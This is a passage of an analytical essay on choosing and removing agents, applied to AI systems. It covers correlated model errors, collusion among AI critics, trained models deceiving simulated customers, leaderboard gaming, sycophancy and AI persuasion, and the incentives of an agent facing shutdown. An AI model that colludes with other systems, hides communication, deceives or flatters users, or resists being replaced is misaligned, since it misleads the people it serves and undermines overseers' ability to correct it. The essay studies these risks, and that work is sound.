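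Suppose the user's estimate of what any policy is worth to her is off by at most η, and she picks the policy with the highest estimate. If the one she picks is really worth V, her estimate of it is at most V + η, and her estimates of the others are no higher. If a company switched to the aligned policy, she would rate that policy at V* − η or more. So if V is more than 2η below V*, the aligned policy looks better to her than everything else on offer, and she would choose it. The rest of the original proof then applies and shows that V is at least V* − 2ε. Either V is within 2η of V*, then, or it is within 2ε. In both cases

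V ≥ V* − 2·max(ε, η)

With an ε of 2 and an η of 10, the doctor may get as little as 55 when an aligned system would bring her 75. Adding companies with more varied aims won't improve this guarantee, because her own misjudgement, η, is the larger of the two errors. Better testing would improve it until η fell to 2.

The bound on η has to cover every policy a company could devise, including those designed to do well in the user's tests. This is hard to achieve for credence goods. A driver who pays for an unnecessary radiator and never finds out has overestimated the garage by the full price of the radiator. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people did only a little better than guessing, even with a debate to help them. If η is as large as everything at stake, the guarantee is empty. With competition, the user may not need an aligned system, but she still needs a reliable way to measure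 how well each system serves her.

She also needs the companies to keep to the policies she measured. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that training a model is expensive and that its weights stay fixed after release. They accept that it will fit less well as AI agents remember more and adapt over time. A company might also replace the model after the doctor signs the contract, or sell one that behaves better in tests than with real patients. She can test again and switch, but a long contract or a costly test would weaken her threat to leave.

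The companies must also reach an equilibrium, and the user must draw the right conclusions from the system's output. Finding such an equilibrium is computationally hard even in simpler games. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised and want future work to give guarantees that don't depend on computationally implausible behaviour.

### Flaws that every candidate shares

Suppose the patient in the example would do better with rest, worth 65 to him, than with any drug, and that all three companies add 10 to the value of any prescription because they profit when patients expect to leave with one. Companies B and C now value drug A at 70, company A values it at 100, and all three value rest at 65. None of them gains by advising rest, so the doctor may never hear that advice. The theorem allows for this through a larger ε. A fourth drug company with the same interest in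 prescriptions wouldn't solve the problem. The market needs a competitor that wants fewer prescriptions, such as a health insurer that pays for them.

Shared weaknesses also reduce what the principal can gain by picking the most capable candidate. The earlier calculation put that gain at r × m(n), measured in standard deviations of quality, and assumed that the candidates were independent. Suppose instead that the qualities of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ. Each candidate's quality then consists of a common part, which accounts for a share ρ of the variance, and a part of its own, which accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ. Switching candidates changes only the individual part, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ), so

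gain = r × m(n) × √(1 − ρ)

where r is now the correlation between the judge's impressions and the individual parts. With an r of 0.5, the gains are as follows.

| Correlation between candidates (ρ) | Gain with 10 candidates | Gain with 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The judge gains less from choosing among a hundred candidates with a correlation of 0.8 than among ten independent ones. The table also overstates the gain from similar candidates, because they are harder to tell apart. If the judge's impressions are as noisy as before, an r of 0.5 falls to 0.25 when ρ is 0.8, which halves the gain again. Her choice cannot change the part that all the candidates share, even if that part is bad.

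Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports, from a comparison of 130 models, that mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. If so, a principal may have fewer differences to choose between as models improve.

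Forecasts follow the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This figure describes errors on particular questions rather than the models' overall quality, so it can't be used directly as ρ in the formula. Two models can miss the same questions by similar amounts and still differ in usefulness.

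A test on Colombian law suggests that shared errors harm majority voting more than they harm choosing a single model to follow. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so a user who could identify that model would do better following it than the majority. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a user could do better still by choosing a model for each question, but only if they could tell which one to believe.

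An AI judge may not help much with that. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks other models' answers, it gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepts mistakes it would have made too. It also marks down more accurate models for being right where it is wrong. Both errors make the candidates look more alike than they are.

None of this directly measures whether AI systems have similar *aims*. Models trained with much the same text and methods might share mistaken aims as well as mistaken beliefs, but an error about Colombian law doesn't establish that they do.

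### Could the candidates agree not to compete?

Even candidates with different aims may prefer to collude rather than compete. In the example of the two shops, personalised policies leave each AI company with 25, though each could have had 75 if both had told the shopkeepers nothing. The theorem can't rule out such collusion, because an equilibrium only means that no company would change its policy alone.

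In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can set up groups of AI systems so that collusion fails. He means systems that answer questions or propose plans while others look for faults, rather than companies in a market. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
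| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Everyone can communicate freely | Information flows only through a few channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others can't easily observe |
| Everyone knows the situation | Participants lack shared knowledge of the situation |

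Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to want the conditions on the right anyway. For example, different critics catch different mistakes, and a model that stays fixed from one problem to the next gives more consistent results.

Suppose 20 critics examine a deceptive plan and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is about 1%. If they are so alike that they all make the same decision, that chance is 80%. The evidence on correlated errors is therefore relevant to collusion too, since two models with different names may not provide the diversity that Drexler asks for.

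By his list, a market with a handful of AI companies looks fairly favourable to collusion, because the companies are few, can study each other's products, and compete again with every new model. But a single company that broke the agreement and offered the aligned policy would win the user. AI debate has only two participants, often copies of one model, and its scoring makes them exact opponents only if they care about nothing except the score.

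Limits on communication may also be hard to enforce, because capable systems may find unintended channels. They might not even need to exchange messages if each could predict how the others would reason, which would be easier for copies of the same model.

Having different aims doesn't remove the incentive to collude either. Two systems that want to use the same resources for different purposes may each prefer half of them to the risk of getting none. Only systems with exactly opposite aims have nothing to gain from any deal, and developers can't yet specify a system's aims that precisely. A developer could instead promise to keep the system that reports a deception and shut down the rest. That works if the systems believe the promise and colluding doesn't offer them something better. Drexler's argument requires only that collusion be preventable in some arrangements. But people would have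 to recognise a safe arrangement before relying on it, and systems much more capable than people may find ways to cooperate that nobody thought to block.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the idea of setting one powerful AI against another, even if the two would actually fight. His *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) compares it to sending Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla, which would damage the city around them. The comparison fits systems that act on their own better than systems that only give advice. The doctor's three advisers can do little harm by contradicting each other as long as she decides what to prescribe. But if she lets the winning system write the prescriptions, the losing systems might do harm to get the job back.

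## What happens when candidates shape the criteria by which they are chosen?

So far we have assumed that the principal knows what she wants and that candidates can only serve it well or badly. But candidates also have a stake in what she looks for. A restaurant, for example, can win customers in at least three ways without cooking better food.

- It can look better by the customer's own standard, for instance by hanging photographs in the window that flatter the food.
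- It can change the measure that stands for the standard. If diners go by online ratings, it can give a free dessert to anyone who leaves five stars.
- It can change what the customer wants. If it salts everything heavily, regulars may get used to the taste and find other restaurants bland.

A customer who finds out about the photographs or the desserts will feel cheated because she still wants good food, but one who has come to like salt has nothing to complain about. In the earlier calculation, misleading photographs and bought ratings lower r, the correlation between her impressions and real quality. Changing her tastes changes what counts as quality, so she could judge perfectly by her new standard and still be worse off by her old one.

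### Wants that the seller supplied

Schumpeter thought that politicians shape the criteria by which voters judge them all the time. He says that the will of the people is "largely not a genuine but a manufactured will", a product of the political process rather than what drives it. Politicians and pressure groups manufacture it with methods much like those of advertisers, by repeating assertions and appealing to feelings. If he is right, a government that gives voters what they ask for may only be satisfying a desire it created.

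The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar argument about consumers in *The Affluent Society* (1958). Nobody has to advertise food to a hungry man, he reasoned, but firms spend heavily to make people want many other things. In what he called the *dependence effect*, the process that satisfies wants also creates them. A firm therefore can't justify making a product on the grounds that it satisfies a want, because the want might not exist without the firm.

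Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex from one another. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. He also pointed out that each producer is only one influence among many, so it can affect people's tastes without determining them.

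Hayek shows that a want can be worth satisfying wherever it came from, but part of Galbraith's argument still holds. If an agent created the want it now satisfies, the principal's satisfaction and her decision to choose the agent again are both weak evidence that it has made her better off.

Voters seem to take many of their opinions from politicians. For *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to see whether their opinion or their choice of candidate came first. In the US presidential campaign of 2000, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions, and Al Gore opposed it. People who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the view of the candidate they already preferred. Lenz found little sign that those who liked the plan moved towards Bush, as they should have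 if they were voting on the issue. Votes responded more to how well politicians seemed to perform, for example on the economy.

Agreement between voters and their government is therefore poor evidence that voters control it. It doesn't follow that leaders can make people want whatever they choose, since many voters probably had no firm view on pension accounts.

The political theorist Lisa Disch argues in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) that representation always shapes preferences, because people often form political demands only when somebody offers to represent them. If so, it makes no sense to ask politicians to leave voters' preferences alone. Disch judges their influence by whether the political system as a whole invites people to object and takes up their objections. A party that persuades people in public, where opponents can answer, does better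 by this test than one that sends each voter a private message.

### Training models to please an audience

With AI systems, researchers can watch an audience's choices shape a candidate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for customers, votes and attention. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. The customers saw only the pitches and couldn't check them against the product description.

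Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the original product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, and flagged any that misrepresented these sources. The table gives results for the training method in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
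|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model won more often and deceived more often, although it was instructed to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's social media posts instead became more accurate.

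The abstract makes the trade-off look worse than it was for sales. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 deceptive pitches per hundred. Even if each additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, deception would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points Llama gained, so it looks more like a by-product than the main source of the gain. On social media, deception could explain more of Qwen's gain, up to 3.1 of 7.5 points.

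Candidates have no reason to avoid false claims when their audience can't check them. El and Zou's experiment used small models and mostly simulated audiences, but real people who compared pitches from Llama before and after training preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

### A ranking that candidates can practise on

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores much like chess ratings. A model 100 points ahead of another should beat it about 64% of the time.

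Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Most of the co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models Chatbot Arena also ranks.

Publishing only the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the versions are identical. If luck makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of n scores will exceed the true one by an average of 11 × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum from the earlier calculation. This is about 6 points for two versions, 17 for ten and 22 for 27. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them.

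*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by 50 to 100 points. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this fades as new votes come in. Under rules LMArena (2025) published that September, companies may still test several anonymous versions and see the results privately, but a score remains preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes.

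Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't help if a developer has picked or trained the version that pleases voters most. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second with long, engaging answers full of emojis, while the public version didn't answer that way. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference".

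Developers can also train on the site's questions and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar questions, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model judges that test, so the result may not carry over to human voters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences. That may be too harsh, since persuasive answers are often good ones, but a buyer can't tell how much of a model's score comes from persuasiveness and how much from quality.

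### Why flattery wins

A politician who panders does what voters already think is right. An AI system can do this for each user separately by telling them they are right, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward in training based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released it.

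Public complaints followed quickly in this case, perhaps because the flattery was blatant. Milder flattery may survive because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For every post used, the forum's members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

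In a second study, 800 people discussed a real quarrel they'd had with either a flattering or a less flattering AI. Those who used the flattering one rated how right they had been 25% higher and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. By Disch's standard this is a bad kind of influence, because users hear fewer of the objections that might have changed their minds.

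People may still prefer a flattering AI when they have alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to a flattering AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

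Some users recognize an AI's flattery and discount it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants compared an AI that always agreed with them to a "yes man" and trusted it less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also found ChatGPT users who said its praise had become meaningless, though only about 1.3% of the discussions it examined raised a trust problem. In Ibrahim's study, 45% of participants chose another AI, which suggests that a frank adviser can attract users, though they may be the people who need frankness least.

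### Can AI systems change what voters want?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI systems can move people's political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a proposed British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The study compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

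The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues, prepare in advance and earn performance bonuses. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points. In another experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and an AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

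The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An AI limited to replies as short and slow as a debater's made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. A speaker's total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up.

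These systems argued about policies, not their own merits, so the study doesn't show an AI persuading people to select it. It is still relevant to selection, because voters choose governments partly by their opinions on policy. A party with a persuasive AI could try to win voters over to its programme instead of changing the programme to suit them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and the participants were paid volunteers, so a campaign would find it hard to get the same attention from the public.

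### When each candidate is best by the standard it creates

Suppose Nadia, a complete beginner, is choosing between two piano teachers. One teaches classical pieces, and his pupils come to care most about playing accurately. The other teaches jazz, and her pupils come to care most about improvising. The table shows how someone with each of these standards would rate a year with each teacher.

| | Judged by someone who cares about accuracy | Judged by someone who cares about improvising |
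|---|---|---|
| A year with the classical teacher | 80 | 30 |
| A year with the jazz teacher | 40 | 70 |
| No lessons | 10 | 10 |

If Nadia picks the classical teacher, she will end up caring about accuracy and think she chose well, since 80 beats 40. If she picks the jazz teacher, she will care about improvising and again think she chose well, since 70 beats 30. To put it generally, let V(c, s) be the value of candidate c by standard s, and let s(c) be the standard that the principal holds after a year with c. The choice of c confirms itself if, for every rival c′,

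V(c, s(c)) ≥ V(c′, s(c))

Both teachers meet this condition, so Nadia can't use her later satisfaction to judge which of them was the better choice. Neither teacher has done anything wrong, and Hayek would point out that a love of jazz is no less real because somebody taught it to her.

Comparing the 80 with the 70 doesn't help, because the two figures come from different standards. A third teacher might score 95 if the pupils end up delighted by anything they play, however badly they play it.

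Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same problem for AI systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob now would rate this at −100. Once he believes, he rates each further dose at +100. If leaving him alone counts as zero and the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories on T days in a row earns

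−100 + 100(T − 1) = 100(T − 2)

From the third day on, the total is above zero, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings will convert him. His story has much the same structure as Nadia's, but most people would call what happens to him manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can make the influence seem desirable, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are acceptable.

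They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count. Using Bob's final preferences lets the system manipulate him freely. They think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this, because people rate an answer only after it has had a chance to influence them. Using his initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical of conspiracies, but if he already believes in them, the system will keep him believing and pull him back if he begins to doubt.

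Serving a person's initial preferences can also leave them with a life they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to dislike it.

A more cautious rule lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Both piano teachers pass, since either is better than no lessons by both standards, but the rule doesn't determine which to choose. In Bob's case, the rule only allows the system to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either permits influence people wouldn't want or forbids too much.

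### Do the obvious remedies work?

Nadia could write down what she wants before her first lesson and judge her teacher by that list a year later. This stops the teacher from changing her criteria, and it suits a principal who knows what she needs, such as a firm that writes its tests before any AI vendor gives a demonstration. But a beginner may write a poor list. If Nadia wants only to play one song at a party, she will reject a teacher who could have given her a lifelong interest. Candidates can also learn what to practise from a published list, as developers did from the site's questions. Keeping the exact test questions secret and frequently replacing them helps with this second problem, but it doesn't improve a poor list.

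An independent evaluator can catch false claims that the principal can't. Given the product description, even another language model could flag the invented silicone. Evaluators also need the power to block a release. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something was wrong, but the company they worked for overruled them because users were happy. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems such as deception even when user tests look good, but this is still a candidate promising to judge itself strictly. An outside evaluator would be better placed to judge, if it doesn't depend on the candidates for money or access. But the principal then has to choose an evaluator, which may be no easier than choosing an agent.

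Waiting before judging gives persuasion time to wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A voter who waited that long would escape most of the influence, but she would probably also lose much of what she had learned from accurate arguments.

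Delay works less well against an agent that stays in contact with the principal. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering AI every other day felt increasingly understood by it. Carroll and colleagues show that judging over a longer period can help or harm. A website that uses misleading headlines gains clicks at first and then loses its readers' trust, so judging it later exposes the trick. Bob objects on the first day and approves from then on, so judging later rewards what he first objected to. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI blamed its flattering update on giving too much weight to immediate reactions. This suggests that users came to dislike the update, much as readers come to dislike misleading headlines. Delay therefore helps if the principal keeps a standard by which she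 can regret her choice.

Rivals have a reason to expose each other's tricks, and they are most useful when they can point to a fact. A competitor can tell customers that the watch case isn't silicone. In the debate experiments, a critic helped when the judge could check what it said, although some critics learned to exploit the judge instead. It is much harder to win a customer by telling her that she likes her present adviser only because it flatters her. Most of Ibrahim's participants chose the flattering AI after trying two alternatives, so a rival that wants their business may do better by flattering them more.

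Hayek's point that no producer can determine people's tastes also assumes that producers push those tastes in different directions. Piano teachers do, but every company that sells an AI companion gains if people come to prefer talking to AI. After three weeks, users of the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their conversations with other people than users of the neutral AI were. Friends, unlike rival companies, have a reason to warn these users, but the users may already find their friends' advice less satisfying than the AI's.

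## Why would a rejected agent give up its position?

A principal may see that her agent is serving her badly and still be unable to get rid of it. Rejecting it changes something only if another agent is ready to take over, she can withstand any harm from the change, and the rejected agent leaves. A patient can usually count on a rejected surgeon to leave, because the hospital or the police would stop him if he ignored her. Voters have no such help because no third party stands above a country to make its ruler hold elections or leave after losing one, as Fearon (2006) points out in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*.

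### What a coin toss could achieve

The philosopher Karl Popper defended democracy as the only system in which citizens can remove a government without bloodshed. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), accepts this defence and asks why a government with soldiers would leave peacefully. He answers that a party can accept losing if it expects another chance to win.

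He imagines that a coin toss decides who governs. The winner takes most of the benefits of office for one term and then tosses the coin again. Voters have no influence, and the government has no electoral reason to behave well because nothing it does changes its odds. Even so, the loser may prefer to wait for the next toss rather than risk a rebellion, and the winner may prefer to toss again rather than provoke one. Peace can then last even if neither side values democracy for its own sake.

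Let D be what a party expects from carrying on under the rules and R what it expects from fighting. Przeworski's condition for peace is that D > R for both sides. Fearon turns it into a formula. Suppose office is worth 100 a term and being out of office is worth nothing. A party that has just lost can fight, which uses up the term it lost anyway. Let q be its chance of winning the fight and then ruling permanently, c the share of the value of office that the fight destroys, and p its chance of winning each later election. From the next term on, complying is worth 100p a term on average and fighting is worth 100(1 − c)q, so the party complies if

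p ≥ (1 − c)q

The table shows the smallest chance of winning later elections that makes it worth a party's while to leave.

| Chance of winning a fight (q) | Fight destroys 40% | Fight destroys 20% | Fight destroys 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 48% |
| 80% | 48% | 64% | 76% |
| 95% | 57% | 76% | 90% |

Suppose office is worth 100 a term, and a government that has just lost an election has an even chance of winning each later one. Leaving is then worth an average of 50 a term. If the government would win a fight to stay half the time, and the fight would destroy 40% of the value of office, fighting is worth only 30 a term, so it leaves. If it would win 95% of the time and the fight would destroy only 5% of the value, fighting is worth about 90, so it stays. To make leaving worthwhile in that case, voters would have to give it about a 90% chance of winning every later election,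 which would leave them almost unable to reject it.

The other side must also prefer elections to fighting, so p also has an upper limit. The range of p that both sides will accept is exactly c wide. If a fight would destroy 40% of the value of office, the parties' electoral chances can vary over 40 percentage points without either side rebelling, compared with only 5 points if it would destroy 5%.

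An agent that expects never to return has a p of zero, so in this model it complies only if it would certainly lose a fight or the fight would destroy everything. A president who faces prison after leaving office is in an even worse position. The same is true of an AI system whose developer would shut it down after a rejection, if the system has aims it could then no longer pursue.

Constitutions can make losing easier to bear by limiting what the winner takes. If office is worth 80 and opposition 20, the 30% in the top left of the table falls to about 17%. But this limit doesn't reassure voters about the agent in the bottom right. Even if that agent won every later election, it would get only 80 a term by complying, compared with about 90 by fighting.

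### When votes no longer measure strength

Przeworski thinks that a vote, unlike a coin toss, shows who would probably win a fight, as long as people are about equally strong and equally well armed. He calls voting "flexing muscles". The losers learn that a rebellion would probably fail, and the winners learn how much resistance they would face if they cancelled the next election. He concedes that once warfare becomes professional and technical, votes no longer show who would win, though they still show who is angry and about what.

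The argument therefore depends on several facts about the parties' strength.

- Each side's chance in a fight has to be fairly close to its chance in an election. An unpopular party with the army behind it has little reason to accept defeat.
- A fight has to destroy a good deal of what both sides want. Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, argues that parties in rich countries comply because they have too much to lose. In the data he cited in 1999, democracies with incomes below $1,000 a head could expect to last about eight years, and none had ever fallen with an income above $6,055 (in 1985 prices). Rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, though.
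- The loser has to stay strong enough to compete again. Przeworski also reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature.
- The two sides have to agree roughly on who would win. If each thinks it has an 80% chance in a fight that would destroy 20%, each wants at least a 64% chance at the polls, and they can't both have it.

Most governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to obey them, so even a well-armed government can lose a fight if it loses their support. The argument would fail for an agent that didn't need people's cooperation, because its q would be high and its c low.

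Fearon raises a different objection, that if elections serve only to let parties take turns, a coin toss would work as well, and if the parties dislike risk, a fixed division of the spoils would be better still. Przeworski answers that a fixed division would leave one side permanently holding the residual rights of control. That side could use them to weaken the other until the agreement was worthless, so the parties take turns holding those rights. Fearon replies that elections are a "bizarrely elaborate" way of drawing lots.

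In his own account, elections help citizens act together. Suppose it takes 1,000 protesters to bring down a ruler, and each person will go only if she expects enough others to join her. Each knows how badly the ruler has treated her but not how he has treated everyone else, so they may all stay at home even if they all want him gone. Everyone sees a cancelled election at the same time. Citizens also learn from a published defeat that many others are dissatisfied, and they then have a common reason to protest if the ruler stays. This explains better than the coin toss why a vote's result matters, but it still relies on citizens being able to bring the ruler down.

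### Do losers really leave?

Many rejected agents do give up their positions. Carnegie Endowment's *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy* (2025) describes how the Botswana Democratic Party conceded defeat in 2024, after dominating the country for the 58 years since independence. Anne Meng collected data on 638 presidential elections in 107 countries from 1980 to 2020 and found that losing incumbents are more likely to concede than losing challengers, according to *Presidential Election Concessions* (2024), a report from Stanford's research centre CDDRL. But incumbents also lose less often, and those who would refuse to leave may be the ones who make sure they don't lose.

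The democracy organisation International IDEA estimates that a losing candidate rejected the result in nearly 20% of elections between 2020 and 2024, according to Common Dreams. A candidate can reject a result without holding on to office, and some of these candidates may have had good reason to complain.

A ruler who would refuse to leave office after losing an election may never lose one. In *Probabilistic Democracy*, Bas and Stone define democracy as the probability that an incumbent who loses an election steps down. They estimated this probability from 932 elections between 1945 and 2008, using a model in which voters take it into account. Their estimate for Vladimir Putin was 36% in 2000 and 44% in 2004. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe what a winner would have done after losing.

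They also conclude that voters often re-elect leaders because they fear the conflict that a defeat might cause. Suppose a voter would gain 20 from a change of government if the incumbent left peacefully and lose 60 if he fought. She will vote for change only if she thinks he is more than 75% likely to leave peacefully. If voters think it is less likely than that, they re-elect him, and an observer may conclude that they like him.

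### The cost of leaving

A supplier can keep dissatisfied customers without threatening anybody, as long as leaving is hard enough. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and try to get things changed, which he called *voice*. A supplier is more willing to listen when customers can leave. But the option to leave can also weaken voice, because the people who would have complained most effectively may be the first to go.

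Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats leaving an organisation as a costly decision that its leaders can prevent by changing policy. Suppose a member of a sports club would gain 80 by joining a rival club, but changing clubs costs her 50, and her club would lose 200 in fees. The club can keep her with an improvement worth slightly more than 30 to her. If she also has a say in how the club is run, she may get much more, because keeping her is worth up to 200 to the club. But if changing clubs costs her more than 80, she can't credibly threaten to leave, and the club can ignore her.

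The rival doesn't have to exist yet. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, calls a market *contestable* if newcomers can enter on equal terms with existing firms and leave without losing what they spent to get in. If a monopolist charges 12 for something that costs 10 to supply, a newcomer can sell it for 11 and leave when the monopolist cuts its price. A monopolist that expects this has to keep its price down from the start.

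Baumol warns that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. Newcomers also have to look as good to customers as the existing firm does, which is difficult for credence goods because customers rely heavily on reputation. It is probably difficult for advanced AI too. An airline that gives up a route can fly its planes somewhere else, but a developer can't recover most of what it spent training a model that nobody wants.

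Even when a good rival exists, a customer may have to pay a *switching cost* to move to it. Suppose moving costs her 500 once, and she can earn or borrow money at 10% interest. The 500 is then worth 50 a year to her, so she will put up with a supplier that is up to 50 a year worse than its rival. In general, with an interest rate i and a switching cost S, the loss she will tolerate is

i × S

a year if she needs the service indefinitely. If she needs it for only three more years, she has less time to recover the 500 and will tolerate a loss of about 201 a year. Doubt about the rival raises the figure too. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the rival is better, and that otherwise it is just the same, she will stay until the possible gain exceeds 100 a year.

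*Coordination and Lock-In* notes that suppliers compete in advance for this power over their customers, for example by making introductory offers. A supplier that expects to overcharge a customer by 50 a year forever could afford to give her 500 at the start, and strong competition might force it to. She then loses nothing overall on price. But if the supplier gains its 50 a year by giving her worse advice instead, the initial discount may be poor compensation, and she may not notice what she is losing.

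### Leaving an AI service

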